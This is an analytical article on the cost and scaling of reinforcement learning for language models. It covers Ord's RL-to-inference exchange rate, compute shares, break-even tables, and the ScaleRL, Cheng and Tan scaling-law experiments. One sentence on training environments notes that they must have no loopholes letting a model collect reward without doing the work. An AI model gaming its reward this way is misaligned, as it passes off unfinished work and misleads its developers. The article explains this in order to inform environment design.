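How far the balance should shift is an open question. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tried to answer it with small models that play chess. They pretrained the models on records of human games, applied RL on chess puzzles, and looked for the best way to divide a given amount of compute between the two. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% when total compute was small to 32% when it was large. A weak model gained more from further pretraining, but RL became worthwhile once the pretrained model was good enough.

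That result favors the developers' view that RL should take a growing share as budgets grow, but it doesn't support giving RL more than half. It also depends on how success is measured. When Shen and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, additional pretraining often improved the larger models more than RL did. Their largest pretraining runs used about 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of what a frontier model uses, and the task was a game in which a program can check every move. RL's best share may also grow with budget for language models, but there is no reason to expect the same percentages.

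### What the next tenfold increase costs

The same facts can be put in terms of price. Call the cost of pretraining 1 and the cost of RL *r*. Training costs 1 + *r* in total, and after a tenfold increase in RL it costs 1 + 10*r*, so the bill is multiplied by

(1 + 10*r*) / (1 + *r*)

| RL cost before (*r*) | Total before | Total after | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.4 | 1.35 |
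| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 |

Ord argues that cheap scaling is ending mainly because RL now takes up a larger share of training costs. A developer that spends 1% as much on RL as on pretraining can scale RL tenfold by increasing its total spending about 9%. Once RL costs ten times as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase raises the total nearly tenfold. Ord estimates that by November 2025 RL had grown about a millionfold while total training costs had at most doubled. Starting from equal spending on RL and pretraining, another millionfold increase in RL would multiply the total by about 500,000.

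The formula also shows why it matters which R1 figure people quote. With ten times more RL, DeepSeek's total spending would have been two and a half times as high using the 20% figure, but only about a third higher using the 4% figure. Both have been quoted as "RL's share", and they suggest quite different limits on how far RL could grow before total spending rose much.

You's cost benchmark is DeepSeek-V3, at about $6 million for 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, pretraining with 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $200 million. A developer at *r* = 0.01 pays $18 million more for its next tenfold increase in RL, and a developer at *r* = 1 pays $1.8 billion more. The $1.8 billion is in the range Amodei expected companies to reach, so a large laboratory may well decide to pay it, but it can't do so every four months.

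If a laboratory's total training compute grows fourfold a year, it grows 1.09-fold in about three weeks, 1.8-fold in five months and 5.5-fold in 15 months. The laboratory can therefore keep scaling reinforcement learning after it uses as much compute as pretraining, but each further tenfold increase takes more than a year.

### What the counts leave out

Nearly all of these figures cover only the run that produced the released model. DeepSeek's reported cost for R1 omits the preparatory experiments the company ran on a smaller model using older A100 chips. The table in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* explicitly excludes discarded runs, retries and experimental branches.

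The compute left out of a reported figure can exceed the figure itself. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in a study whose largest single run took 100,000. The study was designed to compare methods, so its four-to-one ratio is higher than a routine project would need, but a developer working out a new recipe has to make many of the same comparisons. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of openly documented models, describes running every stage after pretraining several times because theory gives little guidance on the settings, especially for RL. When its developers trained the model on worked examples, they tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. The four runs took about 37,000 GPU-hours in total, but counting only the winning run would give about 9,000.

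Pretraining needs experiments too, so excluding them from both totals might not change the ratio of RL to pretraining much. If RL needs more experiments than pretraining, as *Olmo 3* suggests, RL's true share is higher than the published one, and less room remains to scale it cheaply. Josh You thought the overhead from experiments would probably shrink as developers gained experience, but warned that RL might not scale as far as expected if the overhead persisted.

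Deciding what counts as RL is also difficult. For tasks without a checkable answer, developers often have a second language model grade the rollouts. *Thomson* (2026) describes RL stages that reserve 32 extra GPUs for grading throughout, and lists them as a separate block of hardware. Another developer might include them in the RL total or ignore them. DeepSeek's training of its V4 models in 2026 made the boundary even less clear. It trained separate specialists for different subjects, partly with RL, and then trained a single model to reproduce their skills. In the combining stage, the model also writes its own attempts and learns from them. An analyst could count the specialists, the combining stage or both, and each choice would give a different RL total for the same model.

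Some compute is missing from training budgets because it is nearly free. According to Patel and AJ, at least one laboratory generates RL data on chips that would otherwise sit idle when few customers are online. A company needs those chips for peak hours anyway. RL is well suited to this spare capacity because the machines that generate rollouts don't all have to be in one place, whereas a pretraining run can occupy tens of thousands of GPUs at once. A company with many users may therefore have more room for RL than its training budget indicates.

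### Tasks, environments and time

Extra chips help only if there is suitable material to train on. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps of 32 questions amounted to 1.6 passes through its question set, which implies about 208,000 different questions. A run 100 times larger in the same style would need about 21 million. Developers can also reuse a smaller set, as Khatri and colleagues did when they scaled up RL by going through about 53,000 mathematics problems repeatedly. They can also use more compute on each question by generating more rollouts or longer ones.

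Questions stop being useful for training once the model solves them every time, so a better model needs harder ones. The requirements are already strict. In one stage of RL on Qwen3, the Chinese company Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 questions with answers, which seems like very few. Patel and AJ point out that each question had to be absent from the preceding training stage and as hard as possible while still within the model's ability, and that the set had to cover many subjects. To find such questions, developers run the model many times on candidates that they then discard. Laboratories also pay scientists with doctorates to write new ones.

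To train on office work and software tasks, a model has to act inside an environment, which is software that responds to its actions and reports the result, such as a simulated web browser. The environment has to respond quickly, survive crashes, keep the model from interfering with other systems, and have no loopholes that let the model collect the reward without doing the work. Patel and AJ describe building environments at scale as a serious engineering problem, and say that RL takes much larger engineering teams to set up than pretraining does. A count of GPU-hours leaves out both the engineers and most of the environments, which run on ordinary processors. The cost formula above also leaves them out, so it understates the cost of expanding into new kinds of work.

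Patel and AJ see this as an opportunity for developers to spend more, because they think one realistic environment could usefully occupy tens or hundreds of processors. They also expect grading by language models to extend training to subjects such as medicine, for which OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write marking criteria. Both ideas would enlarge the pool of tasks but make each rollout more expensive.

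Long tasks also slow training in a way that more spending can't easily fix. DeepSeek generated R1-Zero's rollouts in rounds of 8,192 and made 16 updates from each round. The run took 650 rounds, which averaged 18 minutes each. Patel and AJ note that computer-use tasks often last several hours. If each round had to wait three hours for its rollouts, 650 rounds would take 81 days, however many chips the developer used. Developers can shorten the wait by starting new rollouts before the old ones finish, but then the model learns partly from rollouts generated by an older version of itself.

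## Measuring what ten times more RL compute buys

To decide whether to pay for ten times more RL compute, a laboratory needs to know how much it will improve the model, but laboratories mostly keep that figure confidential. The most detailed outside estimate comes from Ord, who read it off OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3. He estimates that ten times more RL compute improves a model about as much as tripling its inference compute by letting it reason for three times as long. Most of his conclusions about the price of RL depend on this estimate.

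### Reading the slopes

OpenAI's two o1 charts each plot AIME accuracy over a hundredfold range of compute, or two tenfold steps. The chart from the o3 launch covers four tenfold steps of RL, three from o1's training and one from o3's, on a different version of AIME. Ord's readings give these slopes:

| Chart | Compute increase | Accuracy | Points gained | Points per tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
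| o1, inference | 100x | 20% to 80% | 60 | 30 |
| o1, RL | 100x | 33% to 66% | 33 | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, RL | 10,000x | 26% to 88% | 62 | 15.5 |

Ten times more RL compute therefore added about 16 points, and ten times more inference compute added 30. To gain 16 points from inference alone, a user would have to increase inference compute by a factor of 10^(16/30), or about 3.4. Ord treats the RL line as half as steep as the inference line, which gives 10^(1/2), or about 3.2, which he rounds to 3. With that slope, four tenfold increases in RL compute (10,000 times more) add as many points as two in inference compute (100 times more).

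Ord's rounding makes RL look slightly less effective than the chart suggests. If each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 15.5 to 16.5 points, going from 20% to 80% takes roughly 4,300 to 7,400 times more compute, not the 10,000 Ord uses. But nobody can read a launch chart precisely enough for the difference to matter.

A more serious worry is that percentage points are a poor unit. A score can't go past 100%, and a point near the top may be harder to gain than one in the middle. Converting the scores to odds avoids most of this problem. When 100 times more inference raised the score from 20% to 80%, the odds of a correct answer rose from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1. That is a 16-fold increase, or 4-fold for each tenfold increase in inference. Each tenfold increase in RL multiplied the odds by about 2.0 on the o1 chart and 2.1 on the o3 chart. The exchange rate between inference and RL is therefore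 almost the same in odds as in percentage points.

Evidence from outside the o1 chart supports the inference slope. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet climbed at about the same rate on another AIME-style test, and so did several families of OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Ord acknowledges that other combinations of model and test level off below 80% or have a different, often worse, slope. The RL slope comes only from OpenAI's models on AIME, because he knows of no RL training curves from OpenAI for any other test.

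### Checking the rate against token counts

OpenAI also published charts that compare its models at different answer lengths. Ord finds that o3 needs about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score. Since o3 had about ten times as much RL, this is what his rule predicts. An RL training curve can rise partly because the model is writing longer answers. This comparison separates RL from answer length because o3 reaches the same score with shorter answers.

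RL may not account for the whole saving, however. Epoch AI considers it very possible that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4.1, a newer model than the GPT-4o that probably underlies o1. If the newer base model accounts for some of the saved tokens, ten times more RL compute helps less than three times more inference compute, and Ord's rule overstates the benefit of RL.

Ord also compares o3 with GPT-5 and again finds a threefold gap, on the software test SWE-bench and the science test GPQA Diamond. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-5's RL compute, and Ord inferred the tenfold increase from this same gap, so only the first comparison independently supports the slopes.

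### From the exchange rate to a factor of a million

Each jump from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Ord wanted to know how much more RL would produce an improvement of that size. He had no data that compared RL with pretraining directly, so he went by way of inference:

1. A GPT-sized jump takes 100 times more pretraining compute, which is two tenfold steps.
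2. Getting the same capability from inference takes about 1,000 times more of it, which is three steps.
3. Each step of inference is worth two steps of RL, so RL needs six steps, or 1,000,000 times more compute.

Ord illustrates the result with Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs. To get a GPT-sized jump through RL alone, xAI would have to replace every one of those GPUs with five data centers of 200,000 GPUs each and use five years of the world's electricity production to run them.

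The second link is the weakest. Ord takes it from a 2021 paper by Andy Jones on scaling laws in board games and a 2023 report for Epoch AI by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. Both appeared before o1, so they could not include measurements of the long written reasoning that RL later made worthwhile. Ord calls the combined estimate an educated guess.

Errors in this link also grow quickly, because the next link squares the multiplier. If 100 times more pretraining were worth only 100 times more inference, the required increase in RL compute would fall from a million times to 10,000 times. If it were worth 10,000 times more inference, the required increase would rise to 100 million times. Ord himself does not hold firmly to the exact figure, and put the increase at 100,000 times in the discussion of his post on LessWrong, a site popular with AI safety researchers.

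On AIME, a mathematics contest, ten times more RL is estimated to help about as much as three times more inference. This estimate is better supported than the factor of a million for a GPT-sized jump, and a reader can accept it without accepting any particular figure for that jump.

### How much of the gain comes from longer reasoning

The slopes describe what happens as developers add more RL to a model that already reasons. In an earlier essay, from October 3, 2025, Ord looked at the first step, which turns an ordinary model into a reasoning one. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the model he assumes it started from, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which users nicknamed Sonnet 3.6.

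He plotted 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, drew a line through them, and used the line to estimate what 3.7 Sonnet would have scored with answers as short as Sonnet 3.6's. He credits any gain at that length to RL itself and the rest to longer answers.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (contest problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
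| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (contest problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longer answers used about 30 times as many tokens. Ord estimates that RL raised the total cost of training early reasoning models by only about 1%, so whoever ran the model paid for most of the improvement.

Epoch AI had used the same data to reach a different split, with training and longer reasoning contributing about equally. It measured each contribution by the extra pretraining needed to produce the same gain, and compared 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on and off. But even with extended reasoning off, 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. At 30 points per tenfold increase in tokens, that alone would add 9 to 14 points on an AIME-style test. The half of the gain that Epoch AI attributes to training therefore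 includes some gain from longer answers, which Ord's method removes.

Ord's split doesn't mean that Sonnet 3.6 could have made most of the same gains if users had let it run for longer. One LessWrong commenter asked him whether xAI could get Grok 4's performance by giving the pre-RL version 100 times more inference compute. If not, RL does something that inference can't replace, since it raises the level at which further inference stops helping. Ord agreed that RL makes long reasoning productive and thought most of its benefit came from this, but he pointed out that someone still has to pay for the long reasoning each time.

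Epoch AI accepts much of this, agreeing that scaling inference is often more efficient for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer. It adds that RL also makes some tasks possible that no amount of inference would have reached before, largely because the model can now make good use of longer outputs. The exchange rate between RL and inference compute doesn't apply to those tasks.

Ord says he did the analysis because two people had disputed his emphasis on inference. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued that RL makes models much better at the same token budget. Josh You of Epoch AI thought that the jump in answer length would happen only once and that further gains would come from RL. The Sonnet figures count against Hendrycks's claim, at least for that first step. They can't settle You's forecast because they cover only the step he expected to be unusual. The later comparison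 of o1 with o3 gives his forecast some support, since o3 improved at a fixed answer length. Reaching the same score with a third of the tokens corresponds to scoring about 15 points higher at the same length.

### Could the RL line become steeper?

Epoch AI objects that Ord's evidence is thin. OpenAI removed the compute figures from the o1 charts, there are few data points, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see.

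Ord concedes that he can't check the trend at other companies, but he argues that their models are roughly as good as OpenAI's, which suggests that none of them gets notably more from RL. This is weak support, because a company that got twice as much from each unit of RL compute could have used less of it and ended up with a similar model.

The more important objection is that better methods could increase the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Epoch AI cites the study by Khatri and colleagues, in which an improved RL recipe gained more than twice as much per tenfold step as the method DeepSeek used for R1. The study's runs were much smaller than o1's or o3's, so the comparison may not hold at that scale. But Epoch AI also thinks that OpenAI had little reason to economize on RL at the time of o1 and o3, when it was a small part of the total cost, and that companies have probably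 improved their methods and training tasks considerably since.

*Trust me bro just one more RL scale* (2025), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, is skeptical of a related argument, that better training environments will soon produce a jump in ability. It says that better environments probably already account for a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. If so, the 15 or 16 points per step in OpenAI's charts already include some help from better tasks, and similar improvements would only maintain the current slope. For Epoch AI's argument to hold, the improvements would have to come faster than they did between o1 and o3.

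Another LessWrong commenter, whom Ord addresses as Jacob, asked why the line should be shallow. Ord's post had connected the poor slope with how little information RL gets from each unit of compute, but Jacob pointed out that a constant handicap doesn't change a slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same result, its line on a logarithmic chart would sit further to the right but rise just as steeply. The line would be shallower only if RL became less efficient as training went on. Ord agreed that his explanation didn't quite fit.

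Lengthening answers might explain why scores rise slowly with RL compute. During DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, the average answer grew roughly linearly from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 steps. If answer length keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps, a run with ten times more steps also has answers ten times as long, so it needs 100 times more compute. If the score rises with the logarithm of steps, each tenfold increase in compute then raises it half as much as it would if answers stayed the same length.

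The shallow slope would then result partly from how developers run RL. They could limit the growth in answer length, as Jacob suggested, although Ord's analysis implies that longer answers provide most of the benefit. Jacob also expected some improvement from more and better training data, which developers had neglected while compute for RL was cheap. He guessed that matching the gain from multiplying pretraining compute by a given factor would require multiplying RL compute by that factor raised to the power of 1.5 to 2, whereas Ord's figures imply a power of 3. Under Jacob's guess, a GPT-sized jump would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute.

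Starting from equal spending on RL and pretraining, these are the consequences of changing Ord's assumptions:

| Assumptions | RL increase for a GPT-sized jump | Increase in total training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's | 1,000,000x | About 500,000x |
| Inference gains as much per step as pretraining | 10,000x | About 5,000x |
| RL slope doubles | 1,000x | About 500x |
| Both changes | 100x | About 50x |

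The objections could cut Ord's estimate by a factor of 10,000, but even then a GPT-sized jump through RL alone would cost a developer in this position 50 times its current training budget. A developer that spends only 1% as much on RL as on pretraining could, in the most favorable case, make the jump by doubling its training costs.

Even on Ord's figures, developers should keep putting compute into RL. When every doubling of compute adds a fixed amount, the best split of a budget is proportional to what a doubling adds in each area. By his exchange rates, a doubling of pretraining adds as much as three doublings of RL, and a doubling of inference adds as much as two. He suggested such a split, perhaps 3:1:2 for pretraining, RL and inference, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), a question-and-answer session on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum. RL would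 get a third as much compute as pretraining, whereas xAI's chart for Grok 4 shows equal shares. Ord expects pretraining's share to decline as good text runs out.

A LessWrong commenter thought that the right share of compute for RL could be far higher in practice, because some skills can't be learned from ordinary text with any amount of compute. A developer that wants those skills has to use RL, however inefficient it is. He imagined a case in which 5% would be the best share for skills that either method could teach, but RL took 70% of the budget because only RL could teach the others.

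### Paying once or paying at every use

A tenfold increase in RL compute and a threefold increase in inference compute may improve a model equally, but the developer pays for RL once and for inference every time someone uses the model. Ord notes that inference costs grow with how long a model is in service, how many users it has and how much each one uses it, so a company can't make up for costlier answers by selling more of them. This favors RL when a model has many users.

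Let *R* be the developer's current spending on RL, and let *I* be what it would spend on inference over the life of its next model if answers stayed the same length. Ten times more RL costs an extra 9*R*. If it cuts the tokens per answer by two thirds, it saves two thirds of *I*. The increase pays for itself when

(2/3) × *I* > 9*R*, or *I* > 13.5*R*

Suppose a model cost $200 million to pretrain, the earlier estimate for 10²⁶ FLOP. If each answer is 30,000 tokens long and the developer pays $1 to produce a million tokens, an answer costs 3 cents, and the extra RL saves 2 cents of that.

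| RL spending now | Cost of ten times more | Answers needed to recover it | Inference spending needed | As a multiple of current training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $18 million | 900 million | $27 million | 0.13 |
| $20 million | $180 million | 9 billion | $270 million | 1.2 |
| $200 million | $1.8 billion | 90 billion | $2.7 billion | 6.8 |

Over a year of service, 900 million answers is about 2.5 million a day, and 90 billion is about 250 million a day. Ord says frontier developers already spend more on running their models than on training them. Such a developer easily recovers the cost at the first row's level of RL spending and is close to breaking even at the second row's. To break even at the third row's, it would need to spend nearly seven times as much on running the model as on training it.

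A second tenfold increase is much harder to justify as a way of saving tokens. It costs 90*R*, ten times as much as the first, but saves only two ninths of *I*, because the first step has already removed two thirds of the tokens and the second removes two thirds of what remains. To break even, *I* must now exceed 405*R*, which is 30 times the original requirement. If the developer initially spent $2 million on RL, the first step pays for itself at $27 million of inference spending and the second at $810 million.

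This counts only the savings. A developer could instead keep answers at their old length and charge more for better ones. It could also train later models on the improved model's reasoning, so that some of the benefit outlasts that model. Both would lower the amount of use needed.

Ord doubts that customers will pay for the alternative, which is to keep lengthening the reasoning. In his LessWrong replies, he estimates that many subscribers pay roughly $1 a day. A GPT-sized jump through inference alone would take 1,000 times more inference, or $1,000 a day, and he thinks ordinary consumers will pay at most about $10 a day in the near future. That covers a tenfold increase. The remaining hundredfold depends on inference getting cheaper, which would take four years if costs fall about threefold a year, as he assumes.

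Epoch AI thinks costs fall faster than that, and estimates very roughly that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. That would shorten the four years to between two and three. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

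Ord's rate covers only the cost of running a given amount of inference, while Epoch AI's also counts newer models needing fewer tokens, partly because of additional RL. Using Epoch AI's faster rate to predict when longer reasoning becomes affordable therefore counts some of RL's benefit twice. Epoch AI also warns that the trend may slow and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small, cheap models that account for part of it.

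One of Ord's critics on LessWrong expects customers to pay more anyway. If longer reasoning lets a model finish a longer, more complex job, the job is worth more, and the model only has to cost less than hiring a person to do it. Ord thinks this could happen in some industrial uses, such as coding, but doubts that even those customers will pay 100 or 1,000 times as much for a somewhat more intelligent system.

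## Testing whether the gains level off

The cost calculations assume that each tenfold increase in RL compute improves performance about as much as the one before, as it roughly did for o1 and o3. If the gains shrink, the next increase is worth even less than Ord estimates. Outsiders can't check this on OpenAI's models, so researchers have applied RL to smaller models, fitted a formula to the early results, and trained for longer to see whether the formula still held.

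### The ScaleRL formula

Khatri and colleagues made the largest published attempt in October 2025, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They call their training recipe ScaleRL and describe its progress with a sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

C is RL compute in GPU-hours, and R(C) is the share of attempts that the model gets right after that much training. The other symbols are:

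- R₀: the score before RL.
- A: the ceiling, which the score approaches as compute grows without limit.
- Cmid: the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B: the steepness of the curve. A higher B means that the model covers the distance to its ceiling over a narrower range of compute.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 70%, and has a B of 1:

| Compute, as a multiple of Cmid | Score | Points gained from the last tenfold increase |
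|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20.5% | |
| 0.1 | 24.5% | 4 |
| 1 | 45% | 20.5 |
| 10 | 65.5% | 20.5 |
| 100 | 69.5% | 4 |

A researcher who measured this model only between 0.1 and 10 times Cmid would see the same gain of about 20 points from each tenfold increase and might call the trend log-linear. Over that range, the curve stays within 3 points of a straight line, a difference small enough for noise in test scores to hide. Extending the line to 100 times Cmid gives a score of 86%, while the formula gives 69.5%.

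A smaller B stretches the curve. With a B of 0.5, the nearly straight part widens from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10,000, about the range of OpenAI's chart for o1 and o3. A straight line of that length therefore doesn't rule out a ceiling just beyond it.

The ceiling is also hard to estimate from early results. A second model could also start at 20% but have a ceiling of 100% and a Cmid 1.6 times as large. When both models have used 0.3 times the first one's Cmid, they score 31.5% and 32.6%, although their ceilings are 30 points apart. Shen and colleagues had this problem with their chess models. They concluded that nobody can reliably identify the ceiling without training until the curve flattens, and most of their runs stopped well before that. They therefore used a log-linear formula, which they derived as an approximation to the sigmoid over a limited range.

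### What the ScaleRL runs found

Khatri and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters, using about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held 1,000 of these out of training. After every 100 training steps, the model attempted each held-out problem 16 times, and the average score gave one point on the curve.

For the longest run, the researchers fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict scores over the next 50,000. The actual scores followed the prediction closely. The match was also close for a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, when they fitted the formula to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted scores up to 45,000.

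These successes are less impressive than the amounts of compute suggest, because both models had already made most of their gains when the predictions began. According to the fitted curve for the longest run (a ceiling of 64.5%, a B of 1.70 and a Cmid of about 10,900 GPU-hours), the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run could add at most about 3 points. For Scout, the figures were 90% and 98%. The researchers showed that they could recognize a flattening curve and predict roughly where it would end, but they did not show that they could do this while the model was still improving quickly.

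Even that depended on choosing the right formula. Researchers usually fit pretraining results with a power law, in which the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in compute. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the longest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 100%. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered that to 74%. The sigmoid gave 64.5% both times, and the model did level off at about 65%. (Their search for the best sigmoid considered only ceilings between 45% and 80%, so it could not have returned 100%, but the best fit was well inside those limits.)

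Different versions of the recipe had different ceilings. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about 2 points:

| Run | Fitted ceiling | GPU-hours to reach half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, standard settings | 61% | 2,542 |
| Same model, attempts of up to about 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Same model, 2,048 attempts per step instead of 768 | 64.5% | 10,909 |
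| Llama 4 Scout, standard settings | 71% | 4,242 |

Longer attempts and larger batches both slowed early progress but led to a higher ceiling. A developer who compared the settings after a short run would therefore have chosen the ones with the lower ceiling. Scout surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute and had a much higher ceiling.

Details of the training software mattered too. The chips that generate the attempts and the chips that update the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Doing the final step of that calculation at higher precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. The choice of loss function, the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model, also had a large effect.

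Many other popular adjustments mostly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. They included different ways of averaging over attempts and scaling the advantages, as well as penalties for long answers. Khatri and colleagues also put the order and selection of problems in this group, although in one of their comparisons the ceiling rose when they stopped repeating problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

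The boundary between the two groups is not fixed. When the researchers reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, nearly every version reached about the same ceiling. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in that recipe, though it still helped Scout. The initial comparisons also used runs of only about 4,000 GPU-hours, so their ceilings are less certain than those of the long runs.

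### What the Muse Spark curves add

Meta's curves for Muse Spark, a commercial model, don't clearly show whether the gains continue at a larger scale. Meta claims log-linear growth in pass@1 and pass@16 only for the training tasks, where part of the improvement could come from seeing the same problems again. It calls the rise on held-out tasks smooth and predictable, but doesn't say it is log-linear.

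The rise in pass@16 is mildly encouraging for Meta because it means more problems have at least one success for RL to learn from. If pass@16 had stopped rising while pass@1 caught up with it, the model would have been running out of problems to learn from.

The horizontal axis counts training steps instead of compute, which could also distort the curve. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, using a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. GPU-hours rose faster than steps, but regularly enough that a line that was straight against the logarithm of steps was also roughly straight, though less steep, against the logarithm of GPU-hours. In one run, a tenfold increase in steps corresponded to a gain of about 31 points on the 2024 AIME, and a tenfold increase in GPU-hours to about 22.

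If Muse Spark behaved in the same way, Meta's chart makes RL look more efficient than it is but shows the correct shape of the curve. Muse Spark may have behaved differently, though, since the length of its answers did not grow steadily. Even a straight line against compute could be the middle of a sigmoid, so Meta's charts can't show that Muse Spark has no ceiling or that its ceiling is far away.

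### Two formulas that fit equally well

Cheng and colleagues tested the sigmoid formula against the log-linear one. They trained the Qwen3 model once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued training to step 350, by which point the runs had used nearly twice as much compute as at step 200.

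Over the first 200 steps, both formulas fit the scores with an average R² above 0.99. R² measures how much of the variation in the scores a formula accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit. The figure above 0.99 seems to be for the average score across tests, because R² for individual tests ranged from about 0.85 to 0.99.

Either formula should fit closely over a short range of training, even if the other is right. Cheng and colleagues explain why with a simplified model that picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. RL raises the probability of picking a strategy that works. As long as that probability has changed only moderately, both formulas stay close to the true score. Their maximum error shrinks roughly with the square of the change, so halving the change cuts the error to about a quarter. The formulas' predictions differ noticeably only when training continues far enough,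 so a high R² over a short range is not evidence for either one.

In the additional 150 steps, the model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the model trained on both subjects began to level off and the log-linear formula increasingly overestimated its scores. Predictions for mathematics tests and for the average score were reliable up to about twice the compute. They were less reliable for coding and planning, where scores fluctuated more.

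Doubling compute covers less than a third of one tenfold increase on a logarithmic axis, while the dispute is about the next two or three tenfold increases. The experiment is also small, with fits based on a few thousand GPU-hours. But unlike the ScaleRL fits, it applied the formulas to public tests and to kinds of work that were not in the training data. It matters more to a customer whether a curve fitted to practice problems helps predict results on other work than how well it fits.

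The fitted ceilings show that a short run reveals little about where the gains level off. For the run with both subjects, the fitted ceiling on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming, was 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38% with compute measured in steps, even though the model and its scores were the same. For the run on mathematics alone, the fitted ceiling on the same test was 100%, with the halfway point at more than a million GPU-hours. Cheng and colleagues warn that none of these values establishes a long-run limit.

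### Larger models learn faster, up to a point

In the ScaleRL experiments, only two model sizes were available for comparison. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, covered a wider range, training 63 models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on about 50,000 mathematics problems. (Their conclusion counts 54 experiments.) The models had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They used this power law:

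log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

L is the share of held-out problems that the model gets wrong, C is RL compute, and N is the number of parameters. E(N) sets the starting level for a model of that size, and k(N) is its learning efficiency. If k is 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the number of wrong answers by about 21%. A model that gets 50% wrong would go to about 40%, then 32%, then 25%, so each gain in percentage points is smaller than the last.

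Learning efficiency rose with model size but with diminishing returns, which Tan and colleagues describe with a second formula:

k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N₀ / N)

Kmax is the highest efficiency that a model of any size can reach, and N₀ is the size at which a model reaches half of it. A model of size 3N₀ reaches 75% of Kmax, and one of size 9N₀ reaches 90%. In the experiments, the improvement became noticeably smaller beyond 32 billion parameters. With equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was at first ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one, because each step used less compute and it could take more of them.

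This finding concerns how fast models of different sizes learn, and isn't evidence that RL itself levels off. The larger models still made fewer mistakes at the end of training. The formula also can't detect a ceiling below 100%, because under it the share of wrong answers keeps shrinking towards zero as compute grows. The same kind of curve gave a ceiling of 100% for a ScaleRL run that stopped at about 65%. Tan and colleagues used at most roughly 10²⁰ FLOP per run, less than a fiftieth of the recalculated figure for R1-Zero, so their runs may have ended before the difference became visible.

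One of their findings is relevant to whether a shortage of problems could cause the leveling off. They kept the total number of training examples fixed and varied how often each problem appeared. Repeating problems up to 25 times barely hurt the results, but at 100 repetitions the model overfitted, meaning that it learned the training problems at the expense of its performance on new ones. A developer with a limited set of problems can therefore reuse each one many times, though not a hundred.

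### What a ceiling applies to

A ceiling applies only to the recipe, model and tasks it was fitted to, not to RL in general. The ScaleRL ceiling rose from 61% to 71% with a larger model, using the same method and problems. In Cheng and colleagues' two RL runs, the fitted ceilings on the 2024 AIME were 36% and 47%. When they instead trained the same base model on 40,000 worked solutions from a larger model, without any RL, it scored 63%, so the base model was capable of more than either RL run would have reached.

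The gains plausibly level off because a fixed run uses up the problems that the model solves only some of the time. A stronger starting model would occasionally solve some problems that a weaker one never solves, so it would have more to learn from. This agrees with Shen and colleagues' finding that chess models with more pretraining gained more from each tenfold increase in RL. They saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model that they trained on mathematical text.

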